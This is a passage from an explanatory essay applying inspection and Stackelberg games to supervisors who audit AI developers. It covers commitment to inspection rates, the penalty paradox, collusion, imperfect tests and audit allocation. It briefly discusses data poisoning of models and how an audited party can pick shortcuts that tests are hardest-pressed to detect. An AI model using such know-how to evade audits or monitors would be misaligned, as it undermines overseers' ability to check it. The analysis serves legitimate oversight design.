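# Games between supervisors and AI developers: commitment, collusion and the disclosure of safety evaluations

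## Who plays the oversight game, and what does each side want?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector, who has to find out whether an inspectee keeps a rule, and the inspectee, who would gain by breaking it. The inspector rarely has the means to check everything. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), von Stengel lists arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution among the applications of such models. Oversight of the companies that build advanced AI has the same structure. Somebody has to find out whether a company did the safety work it was supposed to do, checking takes money and staff, and the company would save a good deal by doing less. The models bear on how often to check, whether announcing the checking rule beforehand helps, and what happens when inspector and company find it more comfortable to be lenient with each other.

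### The players

The *developer* is the company that builds the AI system and chooses how much safety work to do: testing for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, and protecting the system from theft. Many developers spend heavily on this work. The models assume only that, at some point, another month of testing costs the company more than the company itself gains. That assumption seems safe when most of the harm would fall on other people. *Cutting corners* means skipping work that the rules or the developer's own commitments require.

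The *supervisor* is whoever checks the developer on the public's behalf, whether a regulator, a public testing institute or an auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for private auditors who would use deep access to non-public information to verify the safety claims of "frontier" developers (those whose systems are at most a year behind the best). Any supervisor wants to prevent harm, partly because it will be blamed if harm occurs, and wants to spend no more on checking than it must.

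The *public* are the people who bear most of the harm when safety work goes undone. Economists call them the principal, because the supervisor acts on their behalf. They make no move in the basic game.

The public can't easily tell how carefully an AI system was tested, partly because a customer who types questions into a well-tested system and a hastily tested one may get much the same answers from both until something goes wrong. Published information is not much more help. As Brundage and colleagues point out, it rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the missing detail is confidential for good reasons, and much of it takes an expert to interpret. Outside testers who get access usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can influence the timing,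 scope and publication of their work. The public therefore depends on a supervisor, and must also worry about that supervisor.

### The example in numbers

A small example shows the conflict precisely. The units could be tens of millions of dollars, but only the relative sizes matter.

- Safety work costs the developer 6.
- An inspection costs the supervisor 1 and always finds a cut corner.
- A developer caught cutting corners loses 10 in all, made up of a fine and a forced repair. The repair comes in time to avert the harm.
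- A cut that nobody detects does harm of 20. Of this, 5 falls on the supervisor (blame, a failed mission) and 15 on the rest of the public.

Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists the supervisor's payoff first and the developer's second.

| | Supervisor does not inspect | Supervisor inspects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | (0, −6) | (−1, −6) |
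| **Developer cuts corners** | (−5, 0) | (−1, −10) |

A *payoff* is the total value of an outcome to a player. Every payoff here is a loss or zero, so the best possible payoff is 0. A *game*, in the technical sense, consists only of what the table contains: the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The rest of the public has no entry because it makes no choices, but it loses 15 in the bottom-left cell and nothing in the other three.

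Safety work is worth doing in this example, since the developer spends 6 to prevent harm of 20, but none of that harm falls on the developer. This is an exaggeration, because a real company whose product does damage can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The supervisor bears only a quarter of the harm. It also loses 1 by inspecting, whatever it finds, because the fine goes to the treasury and catching the developer earns no bonus. By contrast, the inspector keeps the fine in the general model of *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013).

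### Why nothing in the table is stable

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own strategy.

In every cell, either the developer or the supervisor wants to change its choice. The top-left cell, where the developer complies and the supervisor doesn't inspect, has the smallest total loss for everyone together, but a developer who is sure that no inspector will come saves 6 by cutting corners. That moves the game to the bottom-left cell, where the supervisor faces a loss of 5 and would rather lose 1 on an inspection. If an inspection is certain, the developer would rather lose 6 on safety work than lose 10. Once the developer complies, the supervisor gains nothing from spending 1 on an inspection, so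 it stops inspecting and the game returns to the top-left cell.

The order of the figures matters more than their exact values. The supervisor must lose something by inspecting, but less than its own share of the harm (1 against 5), and the developer must lose something by doing safety work, but less than by getting caught (6 against 10). If the supervisor lost 7 by inspecting, it would never inspect, and the developer would always cut corners. If the developer lost only 4 by getting caught, it would cut corners even when it knew an inspection was coming. Kolokoltsov and colleagues similarly require in their model that an inspector facing a violator prefer to inspect and that an individual facing an inspection prefer to comply.

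Ticket inspectors deal with this problem by turning up unpredictably, and the solution in game theory is the same. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, such as inspecting on three days out of ten with no pattern. It doesn't require a coin or a die, as long as the other side cannot predict the choice. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, gives a second interpretation that suits oversight rather well, in which each member of a large population always takes one particular action, and the probability of an action is the share of the population that takes it. A 30% chance of cutting corners can then mean that three in ten developers always cut corners.

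The pair of strategies is stable only if the probabilities are right. If the supervisor inspects too rarely, the developer does best by always cutting corners. If it inspects too often, the developer does best by always complying, and the supervisor then has no reason to keep inspecting. The developer is indifferent between complying and cutting corners only at a frequency in between, and the developer's rate of cutting corners must likewise leave the supervisor indifferent about inspecting. Kolokoltsov and colleagues state that their general model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which inspections and violations both happen with positive probability. A supervisor that only responds sensibly to what it expects will therefore have to accept some corner-cutting, because it would stop inspecting a developer that never cut corners.

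### Where the models come from

The first inspection games came out of the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a ban on nuclear tests.

The smallest case of such a model has two periods and one inspection. The violator will strike at most once and can see whether the inspection has been used. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation and −1 for missing one. Always inspecting in the first period would leave the second unguarded, and always waiting would let the violator strike safely in the first. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should inspect in the first period one time in three, for an average score of −1/3. The inspector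 waits more often than not because an unused inspection deters a violation in the last period without having to be carried out. A testing institute with staff for only a handful of evaluations a year is in a similar position, provided developers can tell how many it has used.

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work that followed into phases. Until about 1968 it centred on a nuclear test ban. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty, researchers turned to accounting for nuclear material, which involved measurement error and statistics. From 1985 they worked on problems raised by the treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Meanwhile, the same mathematics came to be used in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these uses.

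Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, proposed treating an offence as an ordinary choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders need no special psychology, only different costs and benefits from other people. The developer in the example is a company making the same kind of choice. Becker's main question was how much a society should spend on enforcement and how heavily it should punish, given that catching offenders is expensive. He proposed minimising the total loss from offences and enforcement, which generally means tolerating some offences. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, counts the essay among the first to apply economics to law enforcement.

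In Becker's basic analysis, the enforcer has no interests apart from society's. The supervisor in the example does, since it feels only 5 of a harm of 20. Jean Tirole set out the standard model of this difference in interests in a working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), and published it in 1986. His hierarchy has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, and the supervisor may side with the agent. His illustrations include a voter, a government and a regulated firm, as well as a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

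### Commitment, collusion and disclosure

Three things can change the game in the table.

A supervisor makes a *commitment* when it announces an inspection rule in advance and follows it even when it would later prefer not to. Michael Maschler brought the idea into inspection games in 1966, and von Stengel calls it "inspector leadership". When one side commits first and the other responds with its best reply, the outcome is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

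*Collusion*, or a lax deal, is an understanding that the supervisor will check less or hide what it found in return for a *side payment* from the developer. The payment can be money, a future job, a contract or continued access to the developer's systems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two forms by their timing. The supervisor and the agent (here, the developer) can agree to misreport a finding after the inspection, or the agent can pay the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring. Someone who reads every inspection report closely might catch the first kind, but the second leaves no finding to misreport.

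*Disclosure* can mean publishing evaluation results, the amount of effort the supervisor put in, or the test methods. People who call for "transparency" often do not say which of these they mean, though the effects can differ. The public learns about the system from published results and about the supervisor from published records of effort, while publishing the methods may mainly help the developer learn about the next test.

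### What the example leaves out

The game has only one developer, but a real supervisor has several to watch and must divide its effort among them. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Rudolf Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour for one inspector and two inspectees. The inspector should spread its effort over both if each extra bit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the last, and should pick one at random and concentrate on it if each extra bit raises the chance by more. Developers also compete with one another, so a month of testing may hurt a developer more when a rival is about to release.

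The example also assumes that every undetected cut does exactly 20 in damage. In practice, most skipped tests would probably have found nothing, and a few might have prevented a disaster. The 20 can be read as an average, such as a 1% chance of 2,000 in harm, and the analysis still holds if both players go by averages. Supervisors may not. An official who expects to have moved on may care very little about being blamed for an unlikely disaster years away, and in that case the supervisor's 5 is too high.

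Finally, inspections in this game never err. Real tests raise false alarms and miss problems, and testing of AI systems is still new. Suppose that an inspection detects cut corners only with some probability, and that a developer who isn't caught loses nothing. If the supervisor always inspects, the developer's average loss from cutting corners is 10 multiplied by the probability of detection, compared with a loss of 6 from doing the work. With a detection rate below 60%, the developer would therefore cut corners even if the supervisor inspected every time.

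## What does a supervisor gain by committing to inspections in advance?

A supervisor that makes no promises inspects only when it expects an inspection to be worthwhile, and the developer can work this out. In the example, committing to an inspection rate saves the supervisor 0.4 per round and the rest of the public 1.2, and leaves the developer no worse off. However, once the promise has worked, the supervisor would rather not carry out the inspections.

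### The outcome without commitment

Suppose the supervisor inspects with probability *p*. A developer that complies loses 6 either way. A developer that cuts corners loses 10 if an inspector comes and nothing otherwise, which is 10*p* on average. The developer is indifferent when the two losses are equal:

10*p* = 6, so *p* = 0.6

Suppose also that the developer cuts corners with probability *q*. An inspection costs the supervisor 1 whatever it finds. Staying away costs 5 if the developer has cut corners and nothing if it has complied, or 5*q* on average. The supervisor is indifferent when

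5*q* = 1, so *q* = 0.2

Neither side can then gain by changing its own behaviour, and no other pair of probabilities has this property. Harm occurs only when the developer cuts corners and no inspector comes, which happens in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of rounds. On average, the supervisor loses 1 per round and the developer loses 6. The rest of the public loses 15 from each undetected cut, which averages 1.2 per round.

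Each side's probability depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. The developer's payoffs of 6 and 10 determine how often the supervisor inspects, and the supervisor's payoffs of 1 and 5 determine how often the developer cuts corners. This is because a player randomises only when indifferent between its options, and only the other player's behaviour can make it indifferent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this dependence the "strategic incentive effect".

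### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a legislature doubles the loss from getting caught, from 10 to 20. At the old inspection rate, the developer would now lose 12 on average by cutting corners, so it would comply. But the supervisor has no reason to spend money inspecting a compliant developer, so it inspects less often until the developer is indifferent again, which happens at 20*p* = 6, or an inspection rate of 30%. The developer still cuts corners 20% of the time, because the supervisor's payoffs haven't changed. Undetected corner-cutting rises from 8% to 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and the rest of the public lose 2.1 instead of 1.2, while the supervisor and the developer lose the same amounts as before.

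The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime in 1989. As Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise his argument, a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes. They also describe a later version by Pradiptyo, who rebuilt the game with evidence mainly from the UK and again found that harsher punishment reduces enforcement.

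Taken literally, the model implies that fines should be small. If the developer lost only 7 when caught, the supervisor would inspect 86% of the time and undetected cuts would fall to about 3%. I doubt that any legislature would act on this, so the assumption that produces it needs examining.

The paradox may depend on the assumption that the supervisor gets nothing from a fine. In the general model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, where the inspector keeps the fine, the equilibrium rate of violation falls as the fine rises. Violations also fall in the example if the supervisor keeps part of the developer's penalty of 10. The developer cuts corners one time in nine if the supervisor keeps 4, and one time in thirteen if it keeps 8. The paradox therefore holds only when the supervisor keeps none of the penalty.

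The supervisor must also be free to cut back on inspections. If its budget or a statute fixes the inspection rate at 60%, doubling the penalty makes the developer comply, as common sense suggests. Becker's analysis of crime treats the chance of detection in roughly this way, as settled before the offender decides. Becker and Tsebelis disagree mainly about whether enforcers respond to the crime rate they see.

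Bianco and co-authors raised a different objection in 1990. According to Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, the objection was that the model is too simple because the potential offender might agree with the inspector to commit no crime. In the example, the natural deal would be full compliance in return for no inspections. That would save the supervisor 1 per round, but a developer that met the supervisor only once would take the deal and then cut corners.

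In the model, the developer cuts corners less often when inspections cost less or when the supervisor bears more of the harm. Halving the cost of an inspection to 0.5 halves the developer's rate of cutting corners to 10%, as does doubling the supervisor's share of the harm to 10. The inspection rate stays at 60% in both cases, and undetected cuts fall to 4%.

The same arithmetic appears in the training of AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues model one AI system that answers questions and another that decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, the rate of honest answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs, and a harsher punishment for bad answers only lowers the audit rate. They therefore add an outer program that keeps changing both systems' rewards as the systems adapt. With a small language model, this cut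 made-up answers on programming tests by up to 52%. The method would be hard to apply to companies, because a legislature can't revise its fines after every batch of inspections.

### Laboratory tests of the paradox

Field studies have not settled whether harsher penalties deter crime. Rauhut and Junker cite a well-known overview that found no consistent effect of sentence severity, and several studies that did find an effect. They therefore studied the question in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig, where 196 subjects made a total of 5,880 decisions.

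The subjects first earned money in a quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer put them into new groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and one inspector for each. A theft cost the victim 10 points and gave the thief 5. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in the low-penalty rounds and 25 in the high-penalty rounds. Half of the sessions began with 15 low-penalty rounds and half with 15 high-penalty rounds. The inspector's reward stayed the same, so the theory predicts no difference in theft between the low-penalty and high-penalty rounds.

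| Condition | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| High penalty, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| High penalty, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Low penalty, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages. Inspectors inspected less when penalties rose, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was far smaller than the theory requires. Thieves also stole less, which the theory rules out. Harsher penalties reduced theft more than they reduced inspection.

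The rate of undetected theft matters most to the public. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives a rough estimate of 28–29% under the low penalty and about 25% under the high one. The harsher penalty therefore reduced undetected theft slightly, whereas the theory predicts a rise from 8% to 40%. The reduction was small for a penalty four times as large, partly because inspectors checked less often.

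Rauhut and Junker attribute the gap between theory and behaviour to limits on people's reasoning. They simulated players who learn from experience but whose decisions are partly random. Without this randomness, the simulated rates swung around the theoretical values. When decisions were about half random, the simulated rates matched the laboratory data well. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because such randomness pulls every rate towards 50%, and most of the observed rates were near 50%. A developer with a legal department and a supervisor with a planning staff have far more time to think than laboratory subjects, so they may behave more as the theory predicts.

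Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested a game in which theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that bonuses for compliance increase them. As before, a payment can change the rate of violation only by changing the inspector's payoffs. If the inspecting side collects the fines and pays the bonuses, fines make an inspection more attractive and bonuses make it less so. In the experiment, fines did deter violations. In *Bankers, beware*, a briefing that describes the players as employers and workers, they report that bonuses did not make workers try harder and that joint earnings were 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from fines and workers lost. These results fit the theory on fines, but they don't test Tsebelis's case, in which the inspector has no stake in the penalty.

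*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an experiment whose results run against Tsebelis's account of how enforcers behave. It put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of catching a taker, from 25% to 85%, and gave up more points for a higher chance. In two versions of the game a participant also chose the sanction, and in a third the computer drew it at random. Monitoring rose with the sanction when a person had chosen it, but not when the computer had drawn it. Monitors could only lose points by monitoring, so they were presumably acting on a sense of duty or a dislike of theft, and they may have taken a deliberately harsh sanction as a sign that somebody took the offence seriously. A public agency with a strong sense of mission might react in the same way to a new law.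 An agency that must justify every inspection to a finance ministry seems more likely to behave like the supervisor in the example.

I expect higher penalties to reduce corner-cutting somewhat, but also to tempt supervisors to inspect less. How much of the benefit remains depends on whether anything stops them from doing so.

### What an announced rate achieves

Now let the supervisor announce an inspection rate that the developer believes. Which inspections will happen remains unpredictable, and only the rate is known.

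| Announced rate | Developer's best reply | Supervisor's average loss | Rest of the public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | cuts corners | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| 30% | cuts corners | 3.80 | 10.50 |
| 59% | cuts corners | 2.64 | 6.15 |
| 61% | complies | 0.61 | 0 |
| 80% | complies | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100% | complies | 1.00 | 0 |

The supervisor does best by announcing that it will inspect just over 60% of the time. The developer then always complies, so the supervisor's only loss comes from the inspections, about 0.6 on average. Without commitment, the supervisor inspects just as often but loses 1, because the developer cuts corners one time in five. The developer loses 6 in both cases, so it has no reason to oppose the commitment.

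At an inspection rate of exactly 60%, the developer is indifferent between obeying and violating, so it might do either. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what the inspector prefers. He also noted that the inspector does not need this assumption, because a slightly higher rate gives it almost the same payoff. Von Stengel proves the result for every two-by-two game with this pattern of preferences, provided that the inspector prefers the inspectee to obey at the critical rate. The example meets this condition, since at 60% the supervisor loses 0.6 if the developer obeys and 2.6 if it violates.

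In the table, a rate one percentage point too low lowers the supervisor's payoff by more than 2, while a rate ten points too high lowers it by 0.1. A supervisor will rarely know exactly what safety work costs a developer. If the true figure might be 7, it should announce a rate a little over 70% and accept the small loss from inspections that may prove unnecessary.

Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. If the developer loses 20 when caught, an inspection rate just above 30% is enough to keep it compliant, and the supervisor's average cost falls to about 0.3. The higher penalty now saves the supervisor money without allowing any harm, as Becker's analysis would suggest.

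*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) starts from a 2010 theorem by von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir about two-player games with finitely many choices. Except in games with certain kinds of ties, a player who can commit to a mixed strategy (the leader) gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium. Part of the proof is simple, since the leader can always announce its equilibrium strategy. The harder part is to show that the other player (the follower) will not choose a reply that hurts the leader when several replies are equally good for the follower. The leader can prevent this by shifting its announcement very slightly, so that the reply it wants becomes the follower's only best one.

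Leonardos and Melolidakis add that if both players randomise over all their choices in the Nash equilibrium, the leader does strictly better by committing unless its equilibrium strategy is already its safest one, meaning the one with the best worst case. In the example, the supervisor's safest strategy is to inspect every time, which limits its loss to 1. Its equilibrium strategy is to inspect 60% of the time, so it gains by committing.

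They also prove that, without such ties, a leader can improve on its Nash payoffs only by committing to a mixed strategy. If the supervisor promises to inspect every system, the public gains, but the supervisor still loses 1, as it would with no promise. To do better, it has to commit to random checks at a known rate.

Committing brings no advantage in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The supervisor gains in the example because the two sides' interests conflict only partly. When the developer is nearly indifferent between its options, its choice still matters a great deal to everybody else.

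Announcing an inspection schedule deters violations only as long as an inspection remains. In an example of the arms control case with two periods and one inspection, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 if a violation goes undetected. If it is detected, the violator loses 1 and the inspector loses 0.5. The inspector uses its inspection in the first period one time in three, with or without commitment. By von Stengel's formulas, its average loss is 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it. The remaining 1/3 comes from the cases in which the violator sees that the inspection has been used in the first period and violates in the second without risk of detection. Similarly, a testing institute should expect violations once developers can see that it has spent its budget.

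### Why the promise is hard to believe

The supervisor's incentives change once the developer has finished its safety work. An inspection would then cost 1 and find nothing, so the supervisor would rather skip it without saying so. A developer that foresees this will not believe the announcement, and the game returns to its old equilibrium, in which the developer cuts corners one time in five.

Fahad Khalil's "Auditing without Commitment" (1997) models a contract between a principal and an agent. The principal can pay to audit the agent's cost reports but cannot commit to doing so. If the contract made the agent perfectly honest, the principal would have no reason to audit. Some cheating must therefore remain to make auditing worthwhile, as in the inspection game.

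Von Stengel's leadership model deals with the problem by assuming that the inspector uses a "roulette wheel", or some other random device whose probabilities outsiders can verify, and then acts on the result. An AI supervisor could hold a public draw after a developer declares its safety work complete. Everyone would then know whether an inspection was due, so the supervisor could not hide a failure to carry it out. If the draw came before the work, the developer would do the work only when it expected an inspection.

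### Ways to make it credible

A supervisor without a public draw can still publish how many inspections it made, and developers can compare the count with the promised rate. The comparison is weak evidence when there are few inspections. A supervisor that honestly inspects each of ten systems with probability 0.6 will make three or fewer inspections about 5% of the time, so even a count that low does not prove that it broke its promise. Promising exactly six inspections in every ten systems would make a breach obvious, but a developer that can count the inspections would know when all six were over and cut corners on the remaining systems.

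The number of violations found is worse evidence of a supervisor's monitoring effort than the number of inspections, because a supervisor finds no violations if it deters everyone or if it never inspects. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. Where several levels of effort would produce the same number of detections, the authority can get the agent to provide only the lowest of them. Raising the punishment can then reduce deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring that the authority can obtain. If the agent is strongly motivated to fight crime, the authority can instead obtain only high levels of monitoring.

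The experiment by Friehe and colleagues gives another reason to publish the rate. Potential takers saw the sanction but not the monitoring, and they had to guess the chance of detection at each sanction level. Their average guess hardly moved with the sanction, even in the versions where actual monitoring rose with it. They picked the right one of five possible levels in only 28% to 42% of cases, depending on the version. If companies are no better at guessing, a supervisor that quietly inspects 60% of systems may get much less deterrence than it pays for. An announced rate matters even when the supervisor would have kept to that rate anyway. (Publication can also serve as a weapon against collusion, which is a separate matter.)

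A law can require the supervisor to inspect at a given rate, but the supervisor needs a reason to obey it. Skipping an inspection saves the supervisor 1, so it will inspect if it expects to lose more than 1 by skipping, for instance through a court order or a budget cut. Deterring the supervisor this way may be easier than deterring developers, because outsiders can see a missing inspection report more easily than missing safety work.

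A statute has the weakness of staying the same when costs change. If the law fixes the inspection rate at 61% and the cost of safety work rises from 6 to 7, the developer goes back to cutting corners every time. The supervisor's average loss rises from about 0.6 to about 2.6, and the rest of the public lose almost 6. Because a new generation of AI systems can need quite different tests, a law would do better to set a minimum rate and let the supervisor raise it.

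The public can delegate inspections to someone who wants to carry them out. A supervisor that counted the whole harm of 20 as its own would tolerate corner-cutting only 5% of the time, even without commitment, and undetected cuts would fall to 2%. Some corner-cutting would remain as long as inspections cost the supervisor anything. An auditor that earns slightly more than its costs from every audit would avoid this problem, because it would inspect even a developer it knew to be compliant. The private auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could be in this position if their fees were high enough. But an auditor paid by the visit has no particular reason to look hard, and one that depends on the developer for its fees has a reason not to look hard.

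*Reputation.* A supervisor that deals with developers year after year may keep its promise in order to be believed next time. Suppose that everyone notices a skipped inspection and that no developer trusts the supervisor again. Skipping saves 1 today. From the next round on, the supervisor loses 1 per round where it used to lose 0.6, so it is worse off by 0.4 in each. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the promise pays when

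0.4 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, so *d* ≥ 0.71

An agency that expects to exist for decades should pass this test, but an official who has a 60% chance of still being in the post next round, and who cares only about their own record, would fail it. The calculation also assumes that people notice the first lapse. If the supervisor can skip inspections unnoticed, reputation does very little to hold it to its commitment.

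These devices work better together. A statute can require a public draw, published records can show whether the inspections happened, and a supervisor that expects to face the same developers again has more to lose from a gap in the records. None of them guarantees a good inspection, because a supervisor can still turn up on the scheduled day, ask a few easy questions and record a visit.

### Tests that miss things

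So far an inspection has always found a cut corner. If it does so only with probability λ, the average loss from cutting corners at inspection rate *p* is 10λ*p*, so the supervisor needs a rate of at least

*p* = 6/(10λ)

If a test catches a cut half the time, the required inspection rate is 6/(0.5 × 10) = 1.2. The rate can't exceed 1, so no announcement deters the developer.

| Chance that a test catches a cut | Rate needed to deter | Supervisor's loss with commitment | Supervisor's loss without | Undetected cuts without commitment |
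|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 80% | 75% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 10% |
| 70% | 86% | 0.86 | 1.43 | 11% |
| 50% | impossible | 3.50 | 3.50 | 50% |

As the detection rate falls towards 60%, outcomes worsen gradually and commitment still helps. Below 60%, the developer always cuts corners. The supervisor keeps inspecting, because catching half the cuts is worth more to it than the inspections cost, but it can only limit the damage. Without commitment, undetected cuts jump from about 13% just above the threshold to about 40% just below it. A supervisor whose tests fall slightly behind the technology could therefore lose most of its deterrent effect, even if it behaves exactly as before.

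When tests catch only half of all cuts, a larger penalty helps with or without commitment. A penalty of 20 brings the required inspection rate back to 60%. A supervisor that commits to a rate just above that loses about 0.6 on average, down from 3.5. A supervisor that cannot commit loses 2, because the developer still cuts corners 40% of the time, but undetected cuts fall from 50% to 28%. Repeating the test also helps if the repetitions are independent. Two such tests would together catch 75% of cuts, so a rate of 80% would be enough. They would cost 2 per inspection, or 1.6 on average, still much less than 3.5. But two tests of the same AI system may well miss the same cuts, and then the second adds less than this calculation assumes.

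False alarms also weaken deterrence, because developers can be punished even if they did the work. If a test wrongly flags a compliant developer with probability α, and the developer then faces the full penalty of 10, the required inspection rate is 6 divided by 10(λ − α). With a test that catches 80% of cuts and raises no false alarms, the supervisor has to inspect 75% of the time. If the test also flags one compliant developer in five, the supervisor has to inspect every time.

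A supervisor can usually catch more shortcuts by accepting more false alarms, so it has to balance the two. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe how Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir treat this choice. For each rate of false alarms, the inspectee looks for the violation that is hardest to detect, and the inspector looks for the test that performs best against it. The λ in the formula should therefore be the chance of catching a developer that knows the tests and has picked its shortcuts accordingly. For AI systems, that chance may be much lower than the test's success rate against accidental mistakes.

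## What have Stackelberg models of AI regulation found?

The example so far has one developer, one piece of safety work and a supervisor that announces an inspection rate. Several recent papers apply the same leader-and-follower structure to AI, but change who leads, what the leader chooses, or how many things need monitoring. Their most interesting results are side effects, such as developers neglecting whatever an auditor neglects, or a company that may drop its own safety work because a rule obliges its customer to do it. The evidence is nearly all theory and simulation, so it is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

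### Who should move first

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models a game between a company and a regulator. The company chooses a strategy for investment, research and deployment, which determines how its AI systems score on performance, robustness, explainability, fairness, privacy and security. The regulator chooses rules and standards, which impose costs on the company. The company maximises its return, including long-term advantages such as competitiveness, while the regulator minimises the risks from AI.

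Either the regulator or the company can lead, which means moving first, knowing how the other will respond. A company responds to rules by picking the most profitable strategy under them, and a regulator responds to a company's strategy by writing rules to fit it. Zhang and colleagues would let companies lead in civil uses such as shopping recommendations, where a mistake does little harm and regulators struggle to foresee where the technology is going. They would have the regulator lead in military uses and in safety-critical ones such as medicine, finance and self-driving cars, where a mistake may be irreversible and companies don't bear all of the harm.

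Zhang and colleagues propose a second criterion, that the regulator should lead when a system's capability is above some threshold and the company should lead when it is below. The two criteria give conflicting answers for a simple system in a hospital and for a very capable one in a shop. Zhang and colleagues note that combining the criteria gives four cases, but they don't say which criterion applies when the two conflict.

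The paper proposes a framework but makes no estimates. It does not specify either side's objective function or solve for an equilibrium, and it leaves a case study of self-driving cars to future work. Its arguments for each choice of leader are therefore only verbal.

The running example at least shows how much the choice of leader matters. Suppose the developer leads by committing, publicly and credibly, to cut corners in a fixed share of cases without revealing which ones. A published safety policy that promises only a limited amount of testing is fairly close to this. The supervisor has no reason to inspect while that share is below 20%, so the developer picks a share just under 20%.

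| Who leads | Inspection rate | Corners cut | Developer's average loss | Supervisor's average loss | Rest of the public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 20% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Supervisor | just over 60% | never | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Developer | never | just under 20% | 4.8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

When the developer leads, it loses 1.2 less per round than when nobody leads, and the rest of the public loses 1.8 more. The supervisor loses the same in both cases, so it has little reason to object. The example leaves out the benefits of letting companies experiment, which are Zhang and colleagues' main reason for letting companies lead. Still, a government that lets companies move first should expect them to use the advantage.

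### Where a supervisor should look

Most supervisors have more to check than they can manage. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating this problem as a *security game*. In such a game, a defender commits to a randomised plan for guarding a set of targets. An attacker learns the plan, but not where the guards will be on a given day, then attacks one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to schedule patrols.

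Kim and colleagues suggest three uses in AI. An auditor could decide which training data and human feedback to recheck for deliberate corruption, which matters because about 250 corrupted examples can be enough to affect a model. A testing organisation could divide its reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. A company could decide which of its AI models should handle which tasks. The paper is a proposal and reports no results for any of these.

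In a security game, reviewers plan for an attacker who chooses the field where an attack does the most damage on average. Suppose an attack does damage of 9 in medicine and 3 in either law or coding if no reviewer covers the field, and no damage otherwise, and the reviewers can cover only one field at a time. If they divide their time in proportion to the damage, medicine gets 60% and the other fields get 20% each. An attack on medicine then does 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 in damage on average, against 2.4 elsewhere, so the attacker chooses medicine. If the reviewers instead spend 5/7 of their time on medicine and 1/7 on each of the others, an attack on any field does about 2.6 on average. This is the best plan, and it gives medicine, the most dangerous field, more than its proportional share.

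The attacker in this proposal is a saboteur, such as a dishonest annotator, rather than the developer. It can also represent bad luck, on the assumption that failures will happen wherever coverage is worst. This cautious assumption overstates the danger if failures are random. Kim and colleagues defend the similar assumption that attackers know the plan. They argue that contributors can partly learn which samples get rechecked, and that a plan that works against someone who knows all of it should also work against someone who knows less. They acknowledge that estimating the payoffs is a harder problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know whether the payoff for medicine is 9 or 30 can't calculate the right share.

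### How developers respond to an audit plan

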